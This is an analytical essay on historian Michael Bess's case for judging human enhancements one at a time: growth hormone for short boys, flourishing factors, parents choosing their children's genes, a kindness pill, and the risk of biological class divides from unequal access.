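# Michael Bess on Transhumanism and Human Enhancement

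## Michael Bess and the dispute over human enhancement

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, implants or genetic changes to give people traits or abilities they would not otherwise be expected to have. A healthy law student who takes Ritalin to concentrate for longer is boosting an ability that most people have. A gene that let human skin draw energy from sunlight, an imaginary case from the literature, would add an ability no human has ever had. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits. Bioconservatives believe that using technology to alter human nature threatens something worth protecting, such as dignity or equality.

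The American historian Michael Bess argues that society should judge moderate enhancements case by case and postpone radical ones, which puts him in neither camp. According to *Long May We Run*, an interview with him (Kuryla, 2016), Bess earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1989 and has taught at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee ever since. His earlier books cover peace activists in the nuclear age, environmentalism in France and the moral choices of the Second World War. He published an essay on enhancement, "Icarus 2.0", in the journal *Technology and Culture* in 2008, and a book on the subject, *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, in October 2015. Sixteen online appendices, which he lists on his page for the book, contain much of the detailed argument, including his attempt to define "enhancement".

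### The argument from speed

In *A Historian's Take on the Future*, Bess (2015) writes that the shifts from stone tools to metal ones, from foraging to farming, and from muscle to mechanical power each took centuries or longer, so people had time to develop new values and habits. He expects the coming change in human bodies and minds to take four or five decades, or a century at most, and therefore considers society "dangerously unprepared". He has held this view since at least 2008, as Randazzo's *Article Review*, a student's critique of "Icarus 2.0", quotes nearly the same sentences from that year.

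The contrast is less clear than it looks, because in the same article Bess compares the coming change, in sweep and speed, to computers, cellphones and the Web. Those also spread within decades, and societies have lived through them, though not always easily, so speed alone cannot explain why enhancement would be dangerous. His argument depends more on his other premise, that this time the technology will remake people and not just their gadgets. Randazzo argues that a technology that looks unstoppable may still stall, as nuclear power did after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned the public against it. Bess could accept this without giving up much of his argument, since he told Kuryla that people cannot stop the river but can have some influence over where it runs.

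In *Welcome to the Future*, Bess (2016) sorts enhancement technologies into drugs, bioelectronics and genetics. Drugs are already here, since pills developed for narcolepsy or extreme restlessness also seem to sharpen people who have neither. He expected significant breakthroughs in bioelectronics, meaning devices that connect directly with the brain or the senses, within ten to twenty years, and major genetic interventions in perhaps twenty years or more. His evidence for genetic enhancement comes from animals. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien raised the activity of a single gene in mice, and they did five times better than ordinary mice on tests of learning and memory. Bess grants that nothing of the kind is near for humans. He sees more promise in epigenetic changes, which switch genes on or off without rewriting the DNA, because an adult could adopt them and later undo them.

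Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California (USC), was building a prosthesis for the hippocampus, the part of the brain that turns short-term experience into long-term memory. By 2011 his team could switch the formation of long-term memories on and off in rats. Bess reports in the article that Berger believed the first human trials might be under way around 2025, a date that has now passed.

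Work with human patients had begun before the book appeared. USC Today's *Brain prosthesis aims to provide breakthrough for people struggling with memory loss* describes recordings from nine people with epilepsy, in which the team's model predicted with about 90 percent accuracy how one region of the hippocampus would translate signals from another. The team had not yet sent signals back into the brain, but it had done so by March 2018. Beck (2018), in *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds*, reports that researchers recorded the firing patterns behind correct answers in eight epilepsy patients and then played each patient's own patterns back during the task. Memory scores rose by 37 percent over baseline in a test with a short delay and by 35 percent in one with a delay of up to 75 minutes.

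Berger's date was about seven years too cautious for experiments on people, but too hopeful for a device that patients take home. The volunteers in those experiments already had electrodes in their heads because surgeons were looking for the source of their seizures. In a review of the field, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still count eight patients as the clinical evidence for the original method. Nia Therapeutics has a permanent memory implant for people with brain injuries, but it had yet to apply for permission to run its first human trial when Law (2026) wrote *Nia Therapeutics plans FIH memory loss implant trial after FDA green light* in March. The company says the device stimulates the lateral temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, and not the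 hippocampus. According to Ballon (2026), in *From Alzheimer's to PTSD*, Berger's long-time collaborator Dong Song now speaks of meaningful improvements for some patients in five to ten years.

A later result from the same team matters more to Bess's argument than the date. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) stimulated fourteen epilepsy patients with fixed patterns, one for each of five kinds of picture. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and picture type, and gains outnumbered losses by nearly two to one. Almost all the gains came in patients whose memory was already impaired and who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Bess holds that a technology that can heal can also enhance. A study of fourteen patients cannot refute that, but so far the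 device has done little for patients without memory impairment.

### Two camps and ten arguments

Bess places himself between transhumanists and bioconservatives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the desire for new capacities is as old as the human species. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to what he calls the Singularity, a coming period of technological change so fast that it permanently transforms human life. Among the bioconservatives, Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, fears that people will use pills to get what they ought to get from living. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could break up. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that a person whose parents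 selected her genes could no longer regard herself as the sole author of her life.

The book sets out five arguments for each side, which Messerly (2016) summarises in his *Review of Michael Bess', Our Grandchildren Redesigned*. The case against enhancement is that it

- plays God or interferes with nature;
- destroys the qualities that make us human;
- undermines dignity by commodifying human traits, that is, by treating them as products to design, compare and buy;
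- displays hubris and robs life of its meaning;
- rejects the limits that define humanity.

The case in favour is that it

- continues a long history of human control over ourselves and the world;
- expresses a natural desire for new abilities and richer experience;
- replaces blind evolution with evolution under human direction;
- reduces suffering and other constraints on life;
- pursues our potential to become more than we are, which is what gives life meaning.

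Neither list includes unequal access, which many people would name first. Bess treats it separately, as a question of justice. The two lists overlap a good deal. Both sides appeal to meaning and to nature, which critics see as an order to respect and supporters see as a source of restless desire. But critics have no rival claim to set against the argument from suffering, which makes a blanket ban look cruel. They usually answer that relieving suffering is the job of medicine, which is not enhancement. This answer requires a firm distinction between healing and enhancing, and Bess spends much of his first appendix disputing that distinction.

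### The two boys

In *Debates Over the Definition of "Enhancement"*, Bess concedes that no clean definition is possible. He settles for a broad one, in which an enhancement is an intervention that adds qualities or capabilities nobody would otherwise have expected in that person. Enhancements differ in degree, from a zinc lozenge to a complete redesign. They also differ in kind, since one may strengthen a trait, another may add a trait that other people have, and another may create something wholly new. Finally, they differ in whether the benefit comes from beating other people or from being better off than before.

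He then tests three ideas that writers use to mark where enhancement starts: the normal, the healthy and the natural. What counts as normal changes over time. Bess, who is five feet eleven, kept hitting his head in the Doge's palace in Venice, where sixteenth-century builders had made many doorways about five feet nine high. An American who scored an average 100 on an IQ test in 1918 would have scored 75 on the 1978 version. There is also no normal level of kindness or musical talent at which a sensible person would stop. The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans* likewise argues that the meaning of "enhancement" is unclear because the meaning of "normal" is unclear.

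The best-known example concerns health. Two ten-year-old boys, Johnny and Billy, ask a doctor for growth hormone. Tests predict that each will reach an adult height of five feet three. Johnny is short because a brain tumour left him with too little growth hormone. Billy has normal hormone levels but inherited his shortness from his parents, who are both very short. The doctor believes in treating disease and never in enhancing the healthy, so he prescribes the hormone only to Johnny. Bess, who adapted the story from David Allen and Norm Fost, finds this plainly unfair because the boys face the same stigma, anxiety and lost chances in a society that prizes height in men. He directs the example at bioethicists who think it right to restore health but wrong to make anyone "better than well", and for that view he cites *Beyond Therapy*, the 2003 report by Kass's council.

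Bess wrongly treats the story as a grey area in the distinction between treatment and enhancement. One boy has a diagnosable deficiency, the other does not, and the doctor can tell which is which. The problem is that the distinction, even when applied correctly, depends on a difference that does not affect how much each boy needs help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), in its November 2026 revision, describes the logical distinction as clear, even though one drug can serve both purposes, and reports that philosophers disagree about how to apply it and how much moral weight it bears. The two boys are good evidence that it bears less than the doctor supposes.

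A defender of the line could argue more modestly that it marks only what doctors owe their patients and what insurers must pay for, not what is morally wrong. Billy's parents could then buy the hormone elsewhere without anyone condemning them. This position is respectable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of it, but it gives up the moral prohibition that Bess set out to attack. It also leaves Billy worse off than Johnny if Billy's parents can't afford the hormone.

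His definition also has a difficulty with the boys, because what counts as "expected" height depends on the baseline. The hormone makes both boys taller than expected on the day they see the doctor, so both are enhanced by that measure, but only Billy is enhanced if the baseline is set before the tumour. The dispute over healing and enhancing is largely about which baseline to use. Bess does not want to abolish the distinction. He says there is a real difference between mending his broken arm and fitting an implant that lets him throw a bocce ball 300 yards.

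The example of the boys doesn't refute Kass either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects to enhancement because people who study or train understand what they are doing and take part in their own improvement, whereas a drug works on someone who plays no role. This objection doesn't depend on a theory of health. It doesn't apply to height, since nobody grows by effort, but it has some force against a student who takes a pill instead of studying. Bess has shown that one way of stating the bioconservative case fails, but Kass also states it in other ways.

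### Nature, sleep and smart drugs

Some opponents of enhancement say that it violates the natural order, whether God or evolution made it. Bess replies that hardly anything is still natural in that strict sense, because human activity has altered everything from the ozone layer to the enzymes in his liver. Opponents may then argue that people have tampered enough and should stop here. Bess finds wisdom in that, but thinks opponents would do better to drop the word "nature" and ask what kind of half-artificial world people want to live in, and which human relationships and aspects of dignity they want to preserve.

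This is good advice for anyone whose real concern is dignity. It is less fair to people who make the secular argument, for which Bess cites Fukuyama and the philosopher Michael Sandel. They are in part predicting that meddling with a complex balance will bring harm, and past meddling does not make that prediction false. Bess himself allows that a forest meadow is more natural than a city, so the word "natural" still describes a real difference. He also makes much the same prediction when he warns that radical enhancement is likely to have major unintended effects.

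Bess is just as critical of those who support enhancement. In 2008 Henry Greely and several colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that healthy adults should be free to use drugs such as Ritalin and Provigil to think better. In an informal poll of the journal's readers that year, a fifth of the 1,400 respondents had said they already did so. Greely's group put these drugs, along with brain stimulation and future brain chips, in the same general category as education, good health habits and information technology. Bess objects that, by this reasoning, a peanut butter sandwich and an artificial hippocampus are the same sort of thing, since each helps a person think better. He adds that nobody confuses a Boeing 747 with a pogo stick, though both get people off the ground.

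The joke is fair, but it proves less than Bess wants. Greely's group could agree that a brain chip is far more powerful than a night's sleep and still ask why that matters morally, since greater power alone doesn't make something wrong. Bess can hardly object that their definition is broad when his own includes a zinc lozenge. He does improve on their argument by refusing to let the category decide the question. Grouping a chip with schooling can make it seem acceptable without anyone asking what it does to the person who has it. His position on policy is closer to Greely's than his tone suggests, as he supports freer access to such drugs, "somewhat ambivalently".

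Bess agrees with advocates of enhancement that normal human functioning is not an upper limit, that bodies and machines are already entangled, and that a healthy person may have good reason to want improvement. He also shares the bioconservatives' caution and concern for dignity, and he keeps the distinction between healing and enhancing for cases where it is obvious.

### Chastened optimism

Bess, a historian, also explains where the camps came from. In Messerly's retelling, the transhumanists inherit the confidence of Voltaire, Diderot, Locke and Kant, who believed that reason could improve human beings and their societies without fixed limits. Their opponents descend from the conservative and romantic reaction, above all from Edmund Burke, who thought human nature was limited and saw recurring greed and violence rather than progress.

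This lineage fits Bostrom and Kurzweil well enough but fits the bioconservatives badly. Habermas was among the best-known modern defenders of the Enlightenment, and critics of enhancement invoke Kant's idea of dignity, that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Fukuyama's worry about equal rights is also a liberal one. The dispute is at least partly among heirs of the Enlightenment over which of its ideas to protect, and a reader who interprets it mainly through Burke will miss that.

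Bess draws from this history an attitude he calls "chastened optimism". People want both novelty and continuity, so a wise approach must make room for both. His maxim is to "embrace innovation, but proceed critically, incrementally, and cautiously in adopting it", with the record of earlier technologies in view. He would take enhancements one at a time and ask whether each would serve a good human life, which he measures by ten "flourishing factors".

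The historical record supports the maxim better than people's two impulses do, because it gives plenty of reason to expect both real benefits and nasty surprises. Having two impulses does not show that the right policy lies between them. But the maxim is hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. Going step by step works only if there is time after each step to see what happened, and Bess's main worry is that there will not be. He needs someone to slow the process down, which is why he combines his optimism with a plea to postpone radical enhancement.

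Messerly, who favours going further than Bess would, admires the book but complains that it omits religious opposition to new technologies as a motive for conservatism. As it stands, the complaint is wrong. Messerly's own summary of the arguments against enhancement begins with the objection that it plays God. In the appendix on definitions, Bess mentions an order of things "given by God" and refers readers to a collection of Jewish and Christian essays on changing genes that later generations would inherit.

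Part of the complaint still holds, however, because Bess names the religious argument but answers only the secular one. Pointing out that people have already altered the ozone layer does not answer a believer who thinks they had no right to alter it, since breaking a command does not cancel it. Messerly, in turn, assumes too quickly that religion supports only one side. Moeller and Andres Porras (2025), in *Human enhancement, past and present*, find that no major branch of Christianity insists on a particular view of extending human life, and that contemporary Christian thinkers are often ambivalent about it. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century Franciscan, blamed short lives after the Fall partly on human stupidity and thought that medicine and alchemy could restore some of the lost years.

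## A child with chosen traits and a pill for kindness

Judging enhancements one at a time requires a standard, which Bess thinks has to be provisional. In *Viral Frankenstein*, an essay in The Common Reader, he rejects freezing human abilities at today's level as arbitrary, since abilities and moral beliefs have both changed a great deal over the centuries. He also rejects leaving everything to personal taste, because nobody would then have grounds to object to a woman who stays at home all day stimulating the pleasure centres of her brain. He compares humanity to a seventeen-year-old planning for college, who knows that her values will change but still has to choose by the ones she has.

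### Ten measures of a good life

Bess built his standard from two existing lists. The psychologists Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman catalogued 24 strengths of character, such as curiosity, bravery and kindness, and grouped them under six virtues. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, developing the economist Amartya Sen's work on poverty, named ten capabilities that people need to live well, among them bodily health, play and control over one's environment. In *Appendix F*, Bess explains that the psychologists stress what promotes flourishing, while Nussbaum stresses its necessary conditions. He merged entries that overlapped and invented labels for important ones that appeared in only one list. "Humanity" in one list and "affiliation" in the other became interpersonal connectedness. Nussbaum's life, bodily health and bodily integrity, which have no counterpart among the 24 strengths,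 became security. He ended up with ten "flourishing factors", six for individuals and four for society.

| Factor | From Nussbaum | From Peterson and Seligman |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | | |
| Security | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity | None |
| Dignity | Affiliation; control over one's environment | Justice |
| Autonomy | Practical reason; control over one's environment | Courage |
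| Personal fulfilment | Senses, imagination and thought; play | Transcendence; wisdom; courage |
| Authenticity | None | Wisdom; courage |
| Pursuit of practical wisdom | Practical reason; concern for other species | Wisdom; temperance |
| **Societal** | | |
| Fairness | Control over one's environment | Justice |
| Interpersonal connectedness | Emotions; affiliation | Humanity; temperance |
| Civic engagement | Affiliation | Justice |
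| Transcendence | None | Wisdom; transcendence; humanity; temperance |

Bess admits that the sorting took many "judgment calls" and invites readers to suggest revisions. In his scheme, everything under authenticity also appears under personal fulfilment, and everything under fairness or civic engagement also appears under dignity. A drug that made people more curious would score under four headings, because curiosity belongs to the virtue of wisdom, which he lists under all four. So the list works better as a set of questions to ask about an enhancement than as a scoring system.

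A list of this kind can also be used to defend enhancement. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* quotes Elizabeth Fenton, who argued in the journal *Bioethics* in 2008 that enhanced intelligence or athletic ability threatens none of the capabilities in question, such as health, imagination and friendship. Bess could agree about a single athlete or scholar, but many of his worries concern what happens when millions of people adopt the same enhancement, so he wants the effects on society counted as well.

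The list is least helpful when two factors conflict. Bess told Kuryla that the point of making lists is to work out which categories matter most, yet he doesn't rank the ten factors. He comes closer to doing so when he discusses public health. In 2012 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, moved to stop certain venues from selling large sugary drinks, which set bodily health, a part of security, against autonomy. Sarah Conly defends such measures because people often choose badly by their own standards. For example, they want long lives but eat in ways that shorten them. In *Appendix H*, Bess sides with autonomy, calls it "an absolute good" and would rather persuade people than restrict them. But he has just said that the harm of limiting autonomy outweighs the benefit "in most cases", and an absolute good would allow no exceptions. He seems to give autonomy much more weight than the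 other nine factors, but he doesn't specify how much more.

### Genes that parents choose

Germline engineering changes genes before birth in a way that later generations inherit. It goes further than today's embryo screening, which lets parents choose among embryos but not alter them. In *Appendix O*, Bess discusses two claims from Habermas's book *The Future of Human Nature* about a child whose parents have chosen some of her genes. The first is that the choice puts another person's will into her constitution, which makes her less self-governing however kindly her parents meant it. The second is that she may feel it as a straitjacket on what she could become.

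Bess imagines a daughter who learns which traits her parents chose for her. She can follow their plan or defy it, but it has shaped her either way. If she becomes an accomplished musician, she may wonder whether the talent is hers or a role they assigned to her, and even whether her joy in playing comes from a splice in her genes. Nobody could ever tell her, because genes and experience are too entangled to separate.

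Bess concedes that genes only shift probabilities. Parents could nudge a child towards music but could not make her a musician, and children may learn not to mind that their traits were chosen. Still, he concludes that such a child's autonomy is "partially diminished", because inborn traits now help people resist others' influence. A father can press his son to join the family business, but he can't remove the boy's free-spirited, musical temperament. If the father also selects the genes, he shapes the boy through both genes and upbringing, and more of the preferences the son calls his own will have come from someone else.

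McConnell (2010) argues in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship* that the source of a gene makes no difference to anyone's freedom. A gene plays the same part in a child's behaviour whether her parents picked it or chance did, so a child with chosen genes is no more limited than anyone else. Upbringing is not always easier to escape than genes, since some of its effects cannot be undone. McConnell recalls that acquaintances of John Stuart Mill thought him a "manufactured man", able only to repeat the opinions stamped on him, until they heard him hold his own in discussing Wordsworth and Byron. Bess cites Mill as his authority on liberty, which is a little awkward given how deliberately Mill was brought up.

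McConnell is right about any single gene. A child doesn't consent to the genes she gets by chance either, and they are no more her own work than genes her parents chose. Bess measures how much of a person comes from other people, but reducing that share leaves more to luck rather than to the person herself. His account of human nature in *Appendix I* makes the difficulty worse. There he calls the debate over nature and nurture obsolete, because innate tendencies and experience shape each other from conception until death. If so, a person's genes are not an inner self that upbringing acts on from outside.

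This doesn't defeat the argument about ballast, because that argument concerns how genes and upbringing combine. When genes are left to chance, a father's plans and his son's temperament often clash, and the clash gives the son something to resist with. A father who controls both genes and upbringing can make them agree. McConnell compares one gene with an identical gene and so misses this. The effect may be modest, though. Musical parents already tend to give their children both musical genes and piano lessons, and few people think those children are unfree. On Bess's own account, parents who choose genes will have only limited control over the result. So the loss of autonomy is real but small, at least for traits that steer a child towards a particular way of life.

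Other traits are useful in almost any life, and Bostrom argues that improving them would give a child more choice. Habermas answers that parents cannot know that even a good memory will benefit their child, since being unable to forget can be a curse. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015), a broadly sympathetic reading of Habermas, replies that parents never have certainty. A bedtime story could conceivably make a child melancholy, but it is far more likely to help her learn to read. McConnell also finds a bias in Habermas's standard, which faults parents who chose an excellent memory for a child who comes to regret it, but not parents who did nothing and whose child regrets a poor one. Bess is open to a similar complaint, because he dwells on the doubts of the gifted musician and not on the child who longs to play but has no gift.

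Habermas explicitly denies that genes are destiny, though critics have often dismissed him for holding that view. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends him by arguing that the harm lies in how people understand themselves. Knowing that someone chose a gene for her may change how a child sees her own life, whatever the gene does. Habermas thinks she can contest her upbringing in a way that she cannot contest a chosen gene.

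That contrast is weaker than it sounds. Babies cannot answer back, and, as *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* points out, a pregnant woman's diet affects her child before birth, yet nobody thinks this makes the child less the author of her life. Bostrom adds that later generations will probably have the technology to undo their parents' designs. This would be some comfort, but a child could live for years with a trait she hated before anyone accepted her consent to reverse it, and she might hesitate to complain if her parents had paid a great deal for it. Wienmeister ends with a problem for the defence. If the harm does not depend on what genes do, it is hard to say why choosing genes is worse than choosing a school, since Habermas's reason was that genetic changes are irreversible.

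Habermas's view also raises a problem that Bess's case-by-case method cannot solve. Wienmeister cites Leon-Philip Schäfer, who argues that once the technology is available, even an unaltered child can regard her genes as something her parents decided to leave alone. Judging genes one at a time would not prevent that; only keeping the technology from everyone would. Bess comes close to this idea when he imagines a child who catches too many colds and blames parents who were too cheap to buy a decent "Immune Pack".

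### Persons as products

The child with the colds is also guilty of commodification, which means treating people and their traits as products. Bess expects it to be especially common among siblings, who already compare what each of them got. One might have excellent maths skills while the other has a literary flair that nobody values. In his 2015 article, Bess also asks whether there will be genetic fads, such as a decade of blond children, and whether a company that patents an enhancement would partly own or control the body or mind of anyone who has it. A patent lets a company stop others from making or selling its invention, but it doesn't make the company the owner of a patient. Control is a more realistic worry with an implant that needs its maker's continued support.

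*Blurring the Boundary Between "Person" and "Product"* (Bess, 2011), published in *The Hedgehog Review*, presented the idea before the book did. In The Common Reader, Bess's example is Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein, who deliberately blurred that boundary when he made his creature. Bess notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because Frankenstein made a single being and abandoned it in disgust, whereas millions of enhanced people will have chosen to alter themselves in a society that finds this normal. This difference holds for adults, but a child with chosen genes is still in the creature's position because someone else made the choice.

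In *Why upgrading your brain could make you less human*, Bess (2017) describes how people would move from judging products to judging one another. Enhancements have prices, come in better and worse versions, and are eventually replaced by newer ones, but they also alter the self. People would begin by saying that Sara's implant is disappointing and end by saying that Alice runs circles around Sara. This prediction about habits need not come true everywhere. Wearing glasses doesn't turn anyone into a product, although people do rank one another by the universities they paid to attend.

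The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the worry a firmer basis. He argues in *Yesterday's Child* that if gene editing improves every year, the enhancements of one year's children will soon be out of date. That would happen whatever anyone thought about human worth. An adult can replace an old device, but a child may be stuck with the best genes money could buy in the year she was conceived.

Bess's remedies are mostly personal. He says people should remember that they are more than a collection of traits, that nobody can measure or compare the worth of persons, and that friendship and love are not for sale. They should choose enhancements for what these add to life, not to beat others. The advice is sound, but it would do little for parents who expect next year's children to outclass their own, because those parents would need a rule that also bound other parents.

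Underneath lies an idea of dignity, which Bess sets out in *Appendix G* under seven headings:

- individuality: no person is interchangeable with another;
- equal worth: everyone has infinite value, whatever his or her abilities or station;
- permanence: nothing that happens to people can remove this value;
- no degrees: nobody has more or less of it than anyone else;
- ends, not means: nobody may treat a person merely as a tool;
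- respect: other people owe each person respectful treatment;
- comportment: dignity calls for self-respect and restraint in one's own bearing.

On this account nothing can reduce a person's dignity. Bess writes on his page for the book that enhancement could "erode" it, but he explains elsewhere that such phrases really describe an affront to someone's worth. That clears up the wording but leaves a problem for the ten factors. If dignity has no degrees, no enhancement can raise or lower it, and nobody can trade a little of it for better health, so it has to work as a prohibition. This prohibition clearly rules out designing children as organ donors, one of Bess's examples, if the parents want the child only for the organs. It gives much less guidance about the musician, whose parents may have wanted only her happiness.

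Bess takes little here that a reader could trace to Kass. He cites Kass's *Life, Liberty and the Defense of Dignity* in a footnote as one of ten books from which he derived the seven aspects, but does not say which aspect came from which book. When he discusses where dignity comes from, he goes from the Stoics to John Rawls without mentioning Kass. In *Appendix I* he describes Kass's belief that human nature has a core, however hard to define, and that biotechnology threatens it. Bess's own, more modest view is that people can become a great many things but not everything, and that those limits are their nature.

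Bess and Kass are closest on a pill for happiness. In The Common Reader, Bess objects that such a pill takes a shortcut past the struggles and relationships that make life worth living. Kass's complaint about pills is very similar, but Bess credits the philosopher Neil Levy, who calls this the "mechanization of the self".

### The morality pill

A pill for kindness is a harder case, because most of the benefit goes to other people. As Messerly describes it, the pill in Bess's book could make people more inclined to altruism without overriding their free will. Bess would still refuse it, because he thinks the moral worth of a good deed depends largely on the person's intention, and the pill would tamper with that. He accepts that people with free will often behave badly, but thinks freedom is worth it.

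*Appendix H* gives the theory behind this. To act morally, a person must be able to imagine several courses of action and choose among them, be free to act, and intend to follow a sense of right and wrong. Biology, upbringing and the immediate situation all affect these abilities, and Bess thinks the three influences must stay in balance. Upbringing is too strong in a cult that brainwashes its members, and the situation is too strong when dozens of people press someone to make a particular decision. A drug, or a surge of hormones in fear or rage, makes biology too strong, and the person can no longer weigh consequences.

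This explains rage better than it explains kindness. An enraged man stops thinking about what he is doing to others, whereas a drug that made their pain more vivid might help him think about it. Bess counts the ability to put oneself in another person's shoes among the biological factors in moral choice, along with inherited predispositions to feel empathy or not. If someone born with plenty of empathy can act morally, someone born with little presumably could too after a pill made up the difference, as growth hormone would for Billy's height. By Bess's own test, the pill might restore a balance that was missing.

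A man who knows he has a cruel temper and takes a pill every morning to control it is acting on a moral intention, like a drinker who walks home the long way to avoid the pub, so the pill doesn't have to bypass intention either. Bess's objection is much stronger when a court or a government decides who takes the pill. He likens Bloomberg's limit on soft drinks to the reasoning of the philosophers Persson and Savulescu, which he describes as narrowing people's choices in advance to get a good result.

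Mill's principle supports Bess's argument less here than it did in the case of soft drinks. As Bess states it, society may limit a person's liberty where its use undermines the liberty of others. Large soft drinks mainly harm the people who drink them, but cruelty harms someone else. Bess would have a stronger argument if he said that a compulsory pill changes a violent man's desires, while a law against assault only forbids him to act on them.

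Messerly replies that free will may be an illusion, and that he would not mind losing moral meaning if a better world resulted. Even if nobody has free will for the pill to take away, that is no reason to take it. His appeal to results is stronger. A woman who escapes a beating is no worse off because her attacker's restraint came from a pill, and Bess is asking her to suffer for the attacker's freedom. But Messerly's reply depends on the world becoming better, which more altruism does not guarantee. Soldiers have sacrificed themselves for terrible causes, and swindlers live off generous people. His reply also does not rule out a government forcing the pill on citizens who refuse it.

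Evidence for such a pill was thin when Sparrow wrote *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*. Sparrow argues that the science did not support advocates' grand claims about moral enhancement. Some drugs do change how people feel and behave, but people have had such drugs since they discovered fermentation. There was also little data on whether people without an illness could take the modern ones for long without side effects.

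Bess rejects the pill for kindness, but in *Appendix O* he concludes only that the musician's genes leave her somewhat less autonomous. If autonomy matters as much as he says, he should object more to the genes than to the pill. An adult who takes the pill has chosen it and can stop, unless its effects are permanent, while the musician did not choose her genes and may have no way to be rid of them.

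## Unequal access and a divided species

The pill and the musician's genes affect individuals and their families, but Bess is more afraid of what happens when millions of people make such choices. If only the rich can buy strong enhancements, he expects class differences to become biological. If most people buy them, the normal level of ability will rise, and everyone will have to keep upgrading. People who refuse will fall behind, and groups that choose different traits may eventually become separate species. Giving everybody access would remove the danger of a biological upper class, but it could make the other dangers worse.

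### When class becomes biological

Bess told Illing (2016), in *Genetically engineered humans will arrive sooner than you think*, that a person born poor would find it very hard to rise if the rich could buy superior abilities on top of better schools, housing and health care. The separation between rich and poor would become "permanent and intractable". In the film *Gattaca*, an unmodified man reaches the level of the genetically engineered upper caste through willpower. Bess told Kuryla that this was "highly implausible", because no amount of grit would let such a man keep up. He prefers *Limitless*, where a drug boosts intelligence so much that the people who take it could easily rule everyone else.

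The two films describe different dangers. An adult born without the chosen genes may have no way to catch up. Inequality from a drug could be severe, but a government could end it by giving the drug to people who had grown up without it. Bess's warning about writing inequality into biology therefore applies much better to genes than to drugs.

According to Messerly's summary, Bess thinks that rich democracies are unlikely to tolerate a biological class system and that the demand for universal access may lead to violence. The first prediction is doubtful, because democracies already tolerate something similar. In *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, Kornienko (2025) puts the gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest one percent of Americans at about twelve years. Voters might resent a treatment they can't afford more than a gap with many causes, but Bess needs a reason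 like this to expect a revolt.

Bess thinks societies will have to "become Sweden", by which he means sharing the benefits of enhancement publicly and offering it to all citizens as an option. He admits that this would be hard in a rich country and far harder across the planet. "Icarus 2.0", as Randazzo quotes it, says that either people reorganise their societies along "more equitable and civically inclusive lines", or enhancement may tear those societies apart. Bess's encouraging example there is the environmental movement, which took forty or fifty years to grow from a small group into a large one. He gives society about the same amount of time to prepare, and he says inequality has been getting worse in recent decades. Randazzo asks who would pay for mass enhancement and complains that the article assumes the money will be there.

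Enthusiasts usually reply that prices fall. Kornienko also argues that most technologies eventually reach ordinary people, and that many European health systems already provide expensive treatments to those who need them. She adds that the complaint about inequality would condemn almost every medical advance. This is a good argument against banning enhancement for being expensive at first, but Bess wants to share it rather than ban it on those grounds. Falling prices also help less than they seem to, because they come too late for a child who has already been conceived, and the rich stay a version ahead if the newest one is always expensive.

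Some supporters of genetic selection share the worry. In The Latecomer's *The Future of Intelligence*, the physicist Steve Hsu argues that large genetic gains could be fairly safe, because improving one trait need not damage others. But he calls it "a very real concern" that the world could pass through an era of unprecedented inequality, in which some people are selected or engineered and 90 percent are not.

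### Humans 95, Humans XP

If the Swedish solution works and everybody can have the best enhancements, Bess expects an endless series of upgrades, which he calls "Humans 95, Humans XP, Humans 10" after versions of Microsoft Windows. Each round would raise the standard, so people would have to buy the next one to stay where they were. Bess points to professional sport, where drugs have disgraced champions and regulators constantly compete with the developers of banned substances.

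The harm from unequal access depends on how competitive the benefit is, a distinction Bess draws in *Appendix A*. The benefit of Billy's growth hormone is mostly competitive, because if every boy took it, Billy would be taller but still among the shortest. Resistance to infection would help him no matter how many other people had it. Intelligence has both kinds of benefit, since it helps people get into universities and also helps them understand and enjoy the world. This distinction suggests a better policy than public access to every enhancement. A government could pay for enhancements that benefit people regardless of what others choose, and refuse to pay for those that only improve someone's position relative to others.

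A rising standard is not a disaster in itself. The political scientist James Flynn tentatively credited the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores to better education, literacy and nutrition. Societies absorbed that rise over decades, and people did not have to update their schooling every year. Enhancements that adults could change at will might move much faster. In the Vox interview excerpted in Afflictor's *What’s Happening Is Bigger Than Any One Of Us*, Bess welcomes epigenetic changes because they would let a person become a "genetic work in progress" instead of living with her parents' choices. Being able to change would also leave her with no excuse for not keeping up as the standard rose.

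Afflictor adds that states and companies compete as well as individuals. Some will pursue enhancement to gain an advantage, others will respond by doing the same, and the equipment will be much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. A country that tried to stop competing would therefore worry about falling behind its rivals, just as a parent worries about a child falling behind. Fechtel, in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026), already accuses companies that screen embryos of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

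The upgrade cycle makes it hard to judge enhancements one by one. Browne and Clarke (2019), in *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, recommend controlled trials, which would reveal many problems while only a few people were at risk. They concede that some harms may appear only when a whole population adopts an enhancement, and that trials on that scale are usually impractical or too dangerous. A memory drug could pass every trial and still set off a race that left most people more anxious. A reviewer using Bess's societal factors would look for this effect, but would have to predict it rather than observe it.

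### People who refuse

Bess asks whether people who decline enhancement will end up like obsolete technologies, outclassed in health, skill and even the ability to communicate. Competition for jobs could push them to enhance without any law requiring it. Kuryla recalls a passage in the book where enhanced employees work longer and tire less than their colleagues, and an employer who hired the best applicants would soon hire only enhanced people.

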